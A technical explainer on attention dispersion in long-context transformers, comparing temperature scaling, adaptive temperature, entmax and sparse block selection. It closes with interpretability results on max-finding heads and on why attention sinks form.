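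In max retrieval, a score that rose linearly with priority would produce such rows, but a trained network can learn a score that rises more steeply near the top. Suppose it learned the score $-c\ln(1-x)$ for priority $x$. The $k$-th largest of $n$ priorities lies about $k/(n+1)$ below 1, so its score is about $c \ln k$ below the winner's, and Λ is $1/c$ at every length. With $c$ = 4, standard attention at β = 1 would give the winner about 0.92 of the weight, however large the set.

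But this curve rises to infinity as the priority approaches 1, which no network with continuous layers can reproduce. The winner's score would have to be about 11 in sets of 16 and 39 in sets of 16,384. Training on sets of 16 or fewer items also does little to steepen the curve for priorities above 0.999, because two priorities rarely both fall in that range. The slope of a real network's curve therefore eventually stops increasing, and on long enough inputs the required β again grows like $n$.

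### Random keys around a query

The evenly spread row turns out to be one case of a more general result. All four authors of *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* later returned to the question with Giuseppe Bruno and a less regular model. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling limits of long-context transformers*, keep the query fixed and draw $n$ keys at random from the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The critical inverse temperature then grows as

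$$n^{2/(d-1)}.$$

A short counting argument explains the exponent. Softmax gives comparable weights only to keys whose scores lie within about $1/\beta$ of each other. Near the query, a key's score falls by half the square of its distance from the query, so these keys lie within a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. The sphere has $d-1$ dimensions, so a patch of that radius contains about $n\,\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$ keys. This number stays constant when β grows as $n^{2/(d-1)}$. If β grows more slowly, the number of keys the head averages over increases without limit, while faster growth empties the patch until only the nearest key counts.

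In three dimensions the exponent is 1, as in the evenly spread case, because the cosines between a fixed direction and random points on a sphere are spread evenly between −1 and 1. In five dimensions the exponent is ½, and in simulations Bruno and colleagues found that the largest weight changed from small to nearly 1 around that growth rate.

The log n rule assumes a fixed gap between the highest score and the rest. This model has no such gap, because random keys in a fixed number of dimensions come arbitrarily close to any given direction as their number grows. Bruno and colleagues conclude that the different laws don't contradict one another, but reflect different arrangements of the competing scores.

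In practice, the relevant dimension is that of the surface on which the keys lie, which may be much lower than the number of entries in a key (64 or 128). If $d$ is 21, the exponent is 0.1, and β doubles between 1,000 and 1,000,000 items, just as under the log n rule. If $d$ is 64, the formula raises β by only 25% over the same range. The 25% figure is unreliable because the argument assumes that the nearest keys are close to the query. Among a million random keys in 64 dimensions, the nearest has a cosine of only about 0.55 with the query.

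The model also doesn't designate any item as correct, so the best match is just the nearest one. A head that looks for a particular name in a text may have a match that is well separated from all other keys. In that case, the log n rule can be correct even if the other keys are random.

The head's output can still be useful when β grows more slowly than the critical rate. In the model, each value is a fixed matrix times the key, so keys close to the query have similar values. As long as β grows without limit, even too slowly to single out any key, the output approaches the value that a key pointing in the query's direction would have. This doesn't help in max retrieval, because items with nearly equal priorities have unrelated classes.

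### Two trained models with different rates

Hayase and Karakida tested whether the log n rule works best in trained models and found two where it doesn't. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat on books and scientific papers longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens, and raised Qwen's own scaling factor, ln n/ln 8192, to different powers ξ. Perplexity, measured on the second half of each stretch of text, was lowest when ξ was about 2 to 2.5.

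They also repeated Nakanishi's experiment, in which a model learns a separate factor for each length, using a GPT model with 124 million parameters. They fitted $a(\log n)^\xi$ to the learned factors from 64 to 1,024 tokens and found an exponent $\xi$ of 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the training text.

The researchers then estimated the exponent separately, from the growth of Λ in the recorded scores. The GPT rows below use fits at six lengths after 100,000 training steps.

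| Model and texts | Exponent with the best perplexity, or of the learned factors | Exponent from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, books, 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| Qwen, books, 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| Qwen, papers, 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Qwen, papers, 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.74 |
| GPT, SlimPajama | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT, OpenWebText | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The estimate from the scores falls on the correct side of 1 in every row, although nobody fitted it to the other column. According to Hayase and Karakida, the models differ because their competitors lie at different distances below the top score. Λ is the logarithm of a count, divided by a gap, so it grows quickly if the gap shrinks faster than the logarithm. In a representative Qwen row of 32,768 items, about four items, including the winner, lie within 0.33 of the top score, and such gaps shrink quickly as the text gets longer.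 In a representative GPT row of 1,024 items, about six lie within 1.09, and the gap shrinks more slowly. Perplexity and the learned factors are also averaged differently over heads and positions, so the two experiments need not agree exactly even on the same model.

The exponents apply to these ranges of length and shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond them. For Qwen at 32,768 tokens, an exponent of 1 multiplies the scores by 1.15 and an exponent of 2 by 1.33. The rule $1 + 0.24\ln(n/8192)$, which grows only like log n, gives almost the same factors as an exponent of 2 at both test lengths. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Qwen's own factor is too weak at these lengths, but it gives little evidence for any particular curve. Qwen also stretches its rotary position encoding at these lengths, so some of the extra sharpening may compensate for that, as in YaRN.

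The GPT exponent is uncertain because it ranges from 0.31 to 0.62 depending on where the fit begins. Each head also multiplies the learned factors by its own number and adds a constant, so its total factor can grow faster or slower than the shared curve.

### Estimating the rate from recorded scores

To estimate the rate for a particular model, one can adapt the procedure from these experiments:

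1. Choose the heads that are supposed to select something, and texts that are long enough for the largest length of interest. Cut the same texts to at least four lengths, spaced as widely as possible. Keep the position encoding the same at all of them, since changing it changes the scores.
2. Record each row's scores before any length-dependent factor. Sort them and compute Λ as the largest value of $\ln k/g_k$.
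3. Set aside rows with exact ties at the top and report their share. Hayase and Karakida excluded 7% to 9% of the Qwen rows for this reason.
4. At each length, average ln Λ over the remaining rows. The slope of these averages against ln(ln n) is the exponent.
5. Test a few factors near the estimate on the task itself, and not just on perplexity.

The ratio of Λ at the target length to Λ at the training length is often more useful than the exponent, because it requires no assumption about the shape of the curve. If a head works well at 8,192 tokens, and its Λ rises from 2.0 at that length to 2.6 at 32,768, multiplying its scores by 1.3 at the longer length keeps the ratio of β to Λ the same. If the ratios of Λ differ widely between heads, a single factor for the whole model will be too strong for some heads and too weak for others.

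In the Qwen measurements, which covered about 45,000 rows, the median weight of the top item was around 0.001 when β was a tenth of Λ, 0.40 to 0.45 when β equaled Λ, and 0.96 when β was four times Λ. A head need not operate at Λ, and one that combines several items should stay below it.

Λ also includes the sharpening needed to separate the top item from every close competitor. If the runner-up is another token of the same name, or a second copy of the right answer, the head can split its weight between the two without harm, and Λ overstates the sharpening needed. It then makes sense to count the copies as one item. And if the right item doesn't have the top score, Λ measures the sharpening needed to isolate the wrong one. If the scores are normally distributed, for example, a right item five standard deviations above the mean will have, on average, one higher-scoring competitor among about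 3.5 million items.

When β grows too slowly, the head shows the usual signs of dispersion and its two largest weights become nearly equal, even in rows where the right item still gets the largest weight.

If β grows too fast, the entropy of the attention weights falls as the text gets longer, and heads that combined several items at the training length start to copy only one. As in any head with too low a temperature, averages become noisy, and small changes in the scores can switch which of two closely scored items the head selects. Short inputs may look normal whether β grows too fast or too slowly, so both the weights and the task results need to be checked at the longest length the model will use.

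## Setting the temperature from the input, or giving items zero weight

A scaling rule based only on length applies the same factor to every row with the same number of items, even though one row may already put 0.99 of its weight on a single item while another spreads its weight almost evenly. Some methods therefore compute the temperature from the row's own weights or from the query. Others replace softmax with a function that gives low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them doesn't change the other weights.

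### Reading a temperature off the entropy

Veličković and colleagues propose adaptive temperature, which uses the entropy of a row to decide how much to sharpen it:

1. Compute the softmax weights at θ = 1 and their entropy H.
2. If H is 0.5 or less, keep these weights, because the head is already sharp.
3. Otherwise, compute the inverse temperature from a fitted polynomial of degree 4:
$$\frac{1}{\theta} = -1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4.$$
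4. If the result would make θ larger than 1, use θ = 1, so that the method never flattens a row.
5. Compute the weights again at the new temperature.

For the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, the entropy at θ = 1 is 0.95. The polynomial gives an inverse temperature of 1.18, which raises the largest weight from 0.64 to 0.70.

Lowering the temperature can only reduce the entropy or leave it unchanged. With β = 1/θ, the entropy changes at the rate

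$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(s),$$

where Var(s) is the variance of the scores, with each item counted according to its attention weight. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all the scores are equal. In the example it is 0.62, so raising β from 1 to 1.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.06.

### Why a temperature of zero backfires

If lower temperatures always sharpen attention, the simplest remedy would be to set θ to zero in the trained model. This works only where the right item has the largest score. The weight of any item $i$ changes with β as

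$$\frac{d \ln \alpha_i}{d\beta} = s_i - \bar{s},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score, again counted by attention weight. Sharpening therefore helps an item only while its score is above this average. As β grows, the average climbs towards the largest score. A right item in second place gains weight at first, peaks when the average reaches its own score, and then loses everything.

Suppose that a wrong item scores 6, the right item scores 5, and 998 others score 0.

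| Temperature | Wrong item | Right item | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moderate sharpening takes weight from the 998 low-scoring items and gives some of it to the right item, but further sharpening gives nearly all the weight to the wrong one.

Veličković and colleagues fitted their polynomial to inputs on which their max-retrieval model gave a wrong item the largest score. For each input, they tried temperatures from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and recorded the one that gave the right item the most weight. They left out inputs that the model ranked correctly, because the best temperature for those is zero. The polynomial therefore limits the damage when the ranking is wrong, but it sharpens correctly ranked inputs less than would be ideal.

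### Small gains on max retrieval, larger ones after fine-tuning

Adaptive temperature improved the trained model's accuracy on max retrieval without changing its parameters. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.5% at 512 items, from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024, and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. The gains at 64 items and above were statistically significant over ten training runs, but none exceeded four percentage points.

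The polynomial itself limits what the method can do on long rows. With the published coefficients, the inverse temperature never exceeds about 2.4, and it falls below 1 once the entropy passes about 5.9. A row of 380 equally weighted items already has that entropy. If a winner scores 5.69 above 1,999 equal competitors, its weight is 0.13 and the entropy is 7.0, so the method leaves the row as it is, although this row needs sharpening badly. (Above an entropy of about 6.3 the polynomial turns negative. A program should therefore require the inverse temperature to be at least 1. Requiring θ to be at most 1 would let negative temperatures through, and those favour the lowest scores.)

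Veličković and colleagues also tested the method on CLRS-Text, a set of thirty tasks in which a language model carries out algorithms such as sorting. Applying the polynomial to Gemma 2B without training did not work well. The numbers in these tasks often span several tokens, so a head may need to attend to several tokens at once, whereas the polynomial was fitted to a task with a single right item. Refitting it would have required finding out which of Gemma's many heads select something and what each should select.

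They instead replaced softmax with the adaptive version in every head and fine-tuned the model, so that its queries and keys could adjust to the fixed polynomial. It outperformed an ordinary Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on the same tasks, on nearly all thirty algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm. Their inputs take up much of the context window, and Veličković and colleagues suspect that these inputs fall outside the range the polynomial covers. The correction also disappears at high entropy, which may be part of the reason.

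They call adaptive temperature an "ad-hoc" method and state that their theorem still applies to it. The inverse temperature cannot exceed 2.4, so the corrected scores stay bounded and all weights still approach zero on long enough inputs.

### Temperatures learned from the query

A model can also learn which tokens need sharp attention. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Attention*, multiply each query by an inverse temperature computed from the token's own vector $x$ and its position $n$:

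$$\beta(x, n) = \tanh(f(x)) + 1 + \sigma(a)\ln n.$$

Here $f$ is a small neural network, $a$ is a learned number, and the sigmoid σ keeps the last coefficient between 0 and 1. Since tanh is always above −1, β is positive, and multiplying the query by it preserves the order of the scores. Scaling the keys could change that order, because each item would have its own factor. (Leviathan and colleagues use the name "selective attention" for a different method, which explicitly removes excess attention.)

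Zhang and colleagues motivate this with the words "Hinton" and "scientist". Their vectors should be similar, but a specific name calls for a narrower choice of context than a general noun. In ordinary attention, the sharpness of a row depends on the length of the query vector after multiplication by the learned matrices. To give two similar tokens $a$ and $b$ the lengths $L_a$ and $L_b$, the combined query–key matrix W must satisfy

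$$\|W\| \ge \frac{L_a - L_b}{\|a-b\|}.$$

If the two tokens are 0.1 apart and need lengths of 10 and 2, the matrix must be able to stretch vectors by a factor of at least 80. With a separate temperature for each token, a factor of 10 is enough. Large stretch factors can slow training through saturation and make the model sensitive to small changes in the text.

Measurements support this account. In a Pythia language model trained from scratch, the combined matrices were about three times as large without learned temperatures, but the heads still spread their attention more widely. By the measure $1/\sum_i \alpha_i^2$, they effectively drew on 39% of the available items, compared with 26% for heads with learned temperatures. In a toy task with eight tokens, each followed by itself or one of its neighbours in a graph, the model learned a temperature of 0.002 for the token with one possible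 successor and 0.75 for the token with four.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned models could find a five-digit number in a long meaningless text. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 74.4% for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and from 77.6% to 89.5% for a Llama model. These models also scaled their values by learned factors, which can shrink the contribution of irrelevant tokens, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the query temperature alone. The method increases the number of parameters by about 5%, or by less than 0.5% if it reuses the attention matrices.

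A temperature computed from the query doesn't respond directly to the scores in the row. If two rows have the same query and length, but only one has a second score close to its maximum, both get the same temperature. Adaptive temperature would usually give them different temperatures because their entropies differ.

### Query-aware scaling in a model for tables

Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, combine a query-dependent factor with log-length scaling. TabICLv2 is a model with about 28 million parameters that predicts a missing column of a table. The rows to be predicted attend to the $n$ training rows, so attention can disperse on large tables. For each entry $q_i$ of the query, the new value is

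$$\tilde{q}_i = q_i \cdot g_i(\ln n)\cdot\bigl(1+\tanh(h_i(q))\bigr),$$

where $g$ and $h$ are small neural networks. The first factor depends on the length. The second depends on the query and lies between 0 and 2, which keeps it from overwhelming the trend with length.

Because this method gives each entry of the query its own factor, it can change the ranking of the items, for better or worse, which a temperature cannot. For example, a query (1, 1) gives the keys (3, 0) and (0, 2) scores of 3 and 2. Doubling the query's second entry changes the scores to 3 and 4, so the second key now ranks first.

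Qu and colleagues tested query-aware scaling on a toy problem in which a single training example, the anchor, marks one class and a growing number of examples from other classes surround it. Twenty test points near the anchor should get its class. They compared three model versions trained on tables of 1,024 rows. With 15,000 surrounding examples, the version without length scaling failed, and the one with ordinary log-length scaling had become much worse. The version with query-aware scaling still classified all twenty points correctly and had low entropy. Qu and colleagues also report that the complete model performed substantially better with query-aware scaling than without it. Since the method can change both the ranking and the sharpness, neither result shows which change caused the improvement.

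### Functions that return exact zeros

Sparsemax removes the smallest weights by subtracting a threshold τ from every score and replacing negative results with zero. It sets τ so that the resulting weights sum to 1.

Suppose the scores are 2, 1.5 and 0. If all three items kept some weight, τ would be 0.83 and the third item's weight would be −0.83. Weights can't be negative, so the third item gets zero. For the other two, τ = 1.25 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

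The α-entmax family contains both softmax and sparsemax. Its weights are

$$p_i = \bigl[(\alpha-1)s_i - \tau\bigr]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where the brackets with a plus sign mean that negative numbers become zero. Here α is a setting of the function, not an attention weight. At α = 2 the formula gives sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 it gives softmax. Many models use α = 1.5, which drops fewer items than sparsemax. Top-k selection is cruder. It keeps the $k$ largest scores and applies softmax to those.

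| Function | Score 2 | Score 1.5 | Score 0 | Weight of the first item with 998 items at score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Top-2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 |

The last column shows the advantage on long inputs. Once the items with score 0 have dropped out, adding another thousand has no effect.

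Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, calculate the gap this requires. If $k$ items tie for the largest score and all others lie Δ below, the others get exactly zero when

$$\Delta \ge \frac{k^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}.$$

Sparsemax gives all the weight to the top item when its score is at least 1 above every other score, and entmax with α = 1.5 does so when the gap is at least 2. These thresholds are the same for any input length. Softmax needs a gap of 9.1 to give the top item 0.9 of the weight among 1,000 items, and a larger gap for longer inputs.

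### When entmax still spreads its weight

Entmax doesn't guarantee sharp attention. If all scores are equal, it gives every item the same weight, as softmax does. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that if the number of items with non-zero weight grows no faster than $n^b$, with $b$ below 1, then the entropy stays at or below about $b \ln n$. They define dispersion by the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, $\ln n$, and therefore call entmax resistant to dispersion.

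A row can meet that definition while the winner's weight still falls toward zero as the number of items grows. My own calculation, not the paper's, uses $n$ scores spread evenly over a range $R$, as in max retrieval with scores linear in the priorities. Sparsemax keeps roughly the top $\sqrt{2n/R}$ items and gives the winner a weight of about $\sqrt{2R/n}$. With 16,384 items and a range of 5.69, it keeps 76 items and gives the winner 0.026. That is far more than the 0.0003 softmax would give, but the output is still an average over 76 items.

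Low entropy also doesn't show that a sparse head has kept the right item. If that item's score is below the threshold, its weight is exactly zero and the head's output contains none of its content. Softmax would still give the item some weight, and a later layer might amplify its contribution. Tests of a sparse head should therefore record how often the right item gets a non-zero weight, as well as the entropy.

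### Entmax with a learned scale

Entmax can also become too sparse as inputs grow. If scores are random draws from a normal distribution, their range widens slowly with $n$, and more relevant items may fall below the threshold. Vasylenko and colleagues address this with ASEntmax, which multiplies the scores by

$$\delta + \beta(\ln n)^{\gamma}$$

before applying entmax. Each head computes β and γ from the current token. A positive γ sharpens attention as the input grows, while a negative one makes the factor shrink. When they let a language model with 120 million parameters learn a separate factor for each head and length, the heads learned very different curves, and a plain logarithm fitted many of them poorly.

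They trained small models on texts of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. In associative recall, the model must find keys in a list and return the matching values. The other tasks are to reverse, copy or sort a sequence. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers, with α = 1.5 for both entmax versions.

| Task and test length | Softmax | Log-length scaling | Top-32 | Entmax | ASEntmax |
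|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 4,096 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 92.7 | 99.6 |
| Recall, 16,384 | 80.2 | 90.6 | 0.0 | 66.8 | 99.0 |
| Recall, 65,536 | 3.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Reverse, 256 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 28.5 | 96.4 |
| Reverse, 512 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.7 |
| Copy, 4,096 | 85.5 | 95.8 | 0.0 | – | 86.6 |
| Sort, 256 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 79.7 |

(The paper's text gives 96.4% for ASEntmax on recall at 16,384 tokens, but its table gives 99.0%. The published copy results for plain entmax repeat its reverse results, so they are missing here.)

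ASEntmax scored 95.3% on recall at 1,024 times the training length, the most impressive result. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the improvements mainly to sparsity, but exact zeros alone were not enough, since plain entmax did worse than softmax on recall at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. The comparison doesn't include softmax with the same learned scale, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the zeros. Ordinary softmax with log-length scaling did best on copying. Every method scored zero on sorting 512 tokens.

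On max retrieval with 4,096 items, ASEntmax was still over 60% accurate, well above both ordinary softmax and adaptive temperature in the same experiment.

The results for language models show more clearly that low entropy does not guarantee successful retrieval. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested them at 16,000. On scientific papers, plain entmax reached a perplexity of 10.07 and ASEntmax 10.01, compared with 12.71 for softmax (lower is better). But when the models had to find a number planted in a simple text of that length, plain entmax succeeded in only 1.2% of cases, compared with 97.4% for ASEntmax, 75.2% for log-length scaling and 0.8% for softmax. On a harder version of the task at 8,000 tokens, even ASEntmax succeeded in only 25.4% of cases.

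In all these models, half the heads used ALiBi's distance penalty and the other half used no position encoding. The penalty has a stronger effect with entmax than with softmax, because items beyond a certain distance fall below entmax's threshold and get zero weight. The heads without the penalty therefore have to do the long-range retrieval.

### Selecting blocks of text

Top-k selection requires the designer to choose $k$ in advance. With $k$ = 32, a head that should attend to 40 items drops eight of them, and a head that should attend to only one still gives some weight to 31 others.

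*DashAttention* uses entmax to choose a variable number of items, and reduces computation by working with blocks of tokens. It summarises the keys in each block as one vector, scores these summaries against the query, and applies entmax with α = 1.5. It discards blocks with zero weight, then uses softmax to distribute attention over the tokens in the remaining blocks, with a bonus for blocks with larger entmax weights.

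The paper's non-dispersion theorem concerns the averaging of weights across heads. In many language models, several query heads share the same keys, and selection methods average these heads' weights before choosing blocks. If each head uses softmax, the average disperses. If each of $h$ heads uses entmax and keeps at most $n^b$ blocks, with $b$ below 1, the average has at most $h\,n^b$ non-zero weights, so its entropy is at most $\ln h + b \ln n$. As the input grows, the ratio of this bound to $\ln n$ approaches $b$, which is below the ratio of 1 that defines dispersion.

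The theorem assumes that the number of selected blocks grows slowly enough, which may not hold in a trained model. If the number of tokens in the selected blocks keeps growing, the final softmax can still disperse over them.

The researchers converted MiniCPM-4 language models of three sizes to this design and trained them further on texts of 16,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of long-text tests, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 83.6% while skipping about 76% of the blocks. Full softmax attention scored 85.3%, and two methods with top-k selection scored 78.9% and 55.0% while skipping 75%. Keeping a variable number of blocks thus lost less accuracy than keeping a fixed number.

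But the same DashAttention model scored 86.7% when it used full softmax attention during the test. At this length, which matches the training length, skipping blocks reduced accuracy somewhat, so the main benefit of selection was speed. When generating text from an input of 96,000 tokens, DashAttention ran 2.0 times as fast as full attention if it skipped 75% of the blocks, and 3.4 times as fast if it skipped 94%.

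### Weights without a common total

The dispersion theorem doesn't apply to sigmoid attention because each item's weight, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, depends only on its own score. This also makes sigmoid attention poor at ranking items. Scores of 3 and 2 give sigmoid weights of 0.95 and 0.88, so the two items contribute almost equally, whereas softmax gives the first 2.7 times the weight of the second. A head can separate them by shifting all scores down until only the first has a large weight, but the right shift depends on the list. In max retrieval, a priority threshold just below 0.99 would work for a list whose largest priority is 0.995 but would select nothing from a list whose largest is 0.9.

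Small weights also add up. If one item scores 5 and 999 others score −5, the winner's sigmoid weight is 0.99, but the others have a combined weight of 6.7, so the winner has 13% of the total. With the same scores, softmax gives it 96%. In sigmoid attention, the winner's weight therefore doesn't depend on the number of other items, but their combined contribution can still be much larger than the winner's.

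Another proposal, the Differential Transformer, subtracts one set of softmax weights from another. Veličković and colleagues doubt that this avoids dispersion. If the weights in both sets have already shrunk in proportion to 1/n, so have their differences.

### Training signals and fast programs

Methods that give items zero weight also cut off the training signal to them. With top-k selection, changing a dropped item's score has no effect until the item enters the top $k$, when its weight jumps. With entmax, an item's weight grows continuously from zero once its score passes the threshold, but below the threshold its gradient is still zero. If entmax gives all of a row's weight to one wrong item, that row provides no gradient for correcting the choice through this head's scores, while softmax would provide a weak one. DashAttention raises α gradually from 1.25 to 1.5 during training, so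 the model starts with a less sparse function.

Temperature methods have a speed advantage because they work with programs such as FlashAttention, which most large models use to compute softmax attention without storing the full table of weights. Qu and colleagues chose to scale the queries because this sets the temperature without changing these programs. Adaptive temperature needs an additional pass to compute the entropy, even with the memory-saving method described earlier.

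Entmax needs its own programs because it has to search for the threshold τ in every row. Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues say in *AdaSplash-2* that this search is why entmax has been slower than softmax, and they typically reduce it to one or two steps. Entmax over individual tokens still requires every score, so the zeros save only part of the work. DashAttention avoids computing most of the token scores by scoring the block summaries first, but when the paper appeared, the common programs for running language models did not yet support it.

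### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends first on whether the right item has the largest score on long inputs, and then on how many items the head should select and whether retraining is possible.

| Situation | Remedy to try | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The right item scores highest, and its gap stays roughly constant as inputs grow | Log-length scaling | Heads that should average may become too sharp |
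| One known head disperses, and retraining is impossible | Adaptive temperature, with the polynomial refitted to that head at the lengths in use | Small gains; no effect outside the fitted range of entropy |
| Different tokens need different sharpness, and training is possible | Temperature learned from the query, with a length term | The temperature doesn't respond directly to close competitors |
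| A varying number of relevant items score clearly above the rest | Entmax with a learned scale | Relevant items below the threshold contribute nothing; needs special programs |
| The number of relevant items is small and known | Top-k selection | Anything below rank k is lost |
| Long inputs make full attention too slow | Entmax over blocks, followed by softmax | Some loss of accuracy from skipped blocks |
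| A fixed threshold separates relevant items from irrelevant ones | Sigmoid attention | Poor at ranking; many small weights can add up |
| A wrong item scores highest | Retrain the scores or change the position encoding | Sharpening alone gives the wrong item more weight |

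## Testing whether a sharp head has compared the alternatives

If a head gives one item a weight of 0.98, no other item can have a weight above 0.02. By the gap formula with θ = 1, the item's score is then at least 3.9 above every other score. If 999 other items share the remaining 0.02 equally, the gap is 10.8.

A head compares the alternatives only if its choice depends on how they rank on a quantity relevant to the task, so that raising the runner-up above the winner on that quantity changes the choice. The attention weight doesn't show whether the scores measure that quantity.

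### Five processes that produce the same weight

A head can arrive at the same 0.98 in at least five ways:

- **Ranking.** The score rises with the quantity in question, such as price or size, and softmax favours the item that has the most of it.
- **Matching.** The query already describes the item wanted, for example a fruit, and the score depends on how well each key fits the description.
- **Position.** The score depends on where an item stands. The models trained on FIRST, which report the first symbol of a string, need nothing more than this.
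- **Resting on a sink.** The head has nothing to contribute and puts its weight on a token that attracts attention whatever the text is about.
- **Readout.** Earlier layers have already made the choice and marked the chosen item or written it into the query. The head only fetches it.

Only a ranking head compares the alternatives itself, though a readout head can depend on a comparison made earlier in the network.

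### Transformers trained to find the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied heads that do rank the alternatives. They trained transformers with one layer, one head and no feedforward network to output the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. For K = 4, they trained 151 models, each from a different random seed, and the models correctly answered 99.92% of all possible lists on average. They trained another 604 models for K = 5, 10 and 20.

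The heads can't be reading out a comparison made in an earlier layer, because there is no earlier layer. The trained parameters rule out most of the other explanations. Removing the part of the scores that depends on position leaves accuracy at 99.93%, so the heads don't choose by position. They also don't match keys to a description that changes with the query, because the scores hardly depend on which number supplies the query. In the table of scores for every pair of query number and key number, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, and it is nearly the same for all 64 query numbers.

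The remaining score rises with the number's size, by an average of 1.236 per unit after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Softmax therefore gives each number about $e^{1.236} = 3.44$ times the weight of the number one below it. The value path then copies the numbers to the output, where each adds an average of 21.7 more to its own final score than to any other number's. The model outputs the number with the highest total.

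Take a list of 50, 20, 10 and one other number. With the average slope, the weights are:

| Other number | Weight of 50 | Weight of the other number |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 48 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 49 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 51 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 52 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The number 50 has the same score in every row of the table, but the choice switches from one number to the other exactly where their ranking switches. A comparison can therefore arise in the softmax denominator even though no item's score depends on the other items.

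### Near-ties and what the proofs guarantee

The ratio of 3.44 also suggests where such a model should go wrong, by my own calculation from the published averages. If a list contains $c$ copies of the number just below the largest, their combined weight is $c/3.44$ times the largest number's. Four copies would outweigh the largest number, but a list of four numbers has room for only three. With three copies, the largest number has a weight of 0.53, and the right answer leads by about 1.5 points in the output, which is little enough for the model's smaller components to overturn.

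Only 252 of the 16.8 million possible lists have this form, far fewer than the 0.08% that the models get wrong. Lists with two copies of the next lower number and one smaller number make up 0.14%. On these lists, the right answer leads by almost 6 points, so an average model should get them right. But the step of 1.24 is an average over all the numbers, and the lead would shrink if the step between two particular neighbours were smaller.

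Repeated numbers affect the winner's weight more than the length of the list does. If all the numbers differ, the winner keeps at least 0.71 of the weight, even when the list contains all 64 possible numbers, because each step down divides the weight by 3.44.

Copying is a second source of error, because it is unreliable for numbers up to about 6. This matters only when the largest number in the list is that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

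Gross and colleagues also proved minimum accuracies for the trained models. The simplest proof runs a model on every possible list. Another uses the structure just described to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last one in the list and one other. Attention returns a weighted average, so if the model is right on all the simple lists built from the numbers in a list with more different numbers, it must also be right on that list. For K = 4, this takes about four million times fewer operations than the exhaustive check.

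| K | Measured accuracy | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.92% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 99.90% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 99.88% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% |

(These are averages over the trained models with numbers up to 63. For K above 4, the measured accuracies are estimates from samples.)

Each proof guarantees that one particular model is right on at least the stated share of all lists of that length. It doesn't cover longer lists, and it assumes exact arithmetic, without rounding. It also doesn't show how the model reaches its answers. Even the exhaustive check, which gives the best guarantee, requires no understanding of the head. The evidence that the head ranks comes from the measurements of its scores.

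Nobody has yet extended these guarantees to large language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to automate the proofs using a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal vectors into separate features. The bounds were informative for single feedforward layers but useless for a whole model.

### Why attention sinks form

Many heads in a large language model attend most sharply to a token that has little to do with the text, usually the first. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong attention sinks of this kind.

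One cause is the softmax formula itself. The weights have to sum to 1 even if no item is relevant, as the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) points out, so a head with nothing to add still has to put its weight somewhere. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks leave no alternative. In the task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The argument for a single layer goes as follows:

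1. At an ordinary position the output has to be zero, so any token that gets substantial weight there must have a value close to zero.
2. At the trigger, the head has to return the average of the ordinary tokens, so their values can't be close to zero.
3. The first token carries no content, so its value can be zero. Nearly all the weight at ordinary positions must therefore go to it.

In models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position. If ReLU replaces softmax, the attention weights need not sum to 1, and the model can do the same task without a sink. Trained models behaved as the theorems predict.

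Barbero and colleagues propose a further reason. A head that puts most of its attention on a sink mixes very little information between tokens, which helps a deep network avoid rank collapse. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the special token at the start. The two explanations are compatible, since a head that leaves most tokens unchanged also limits the mixing.

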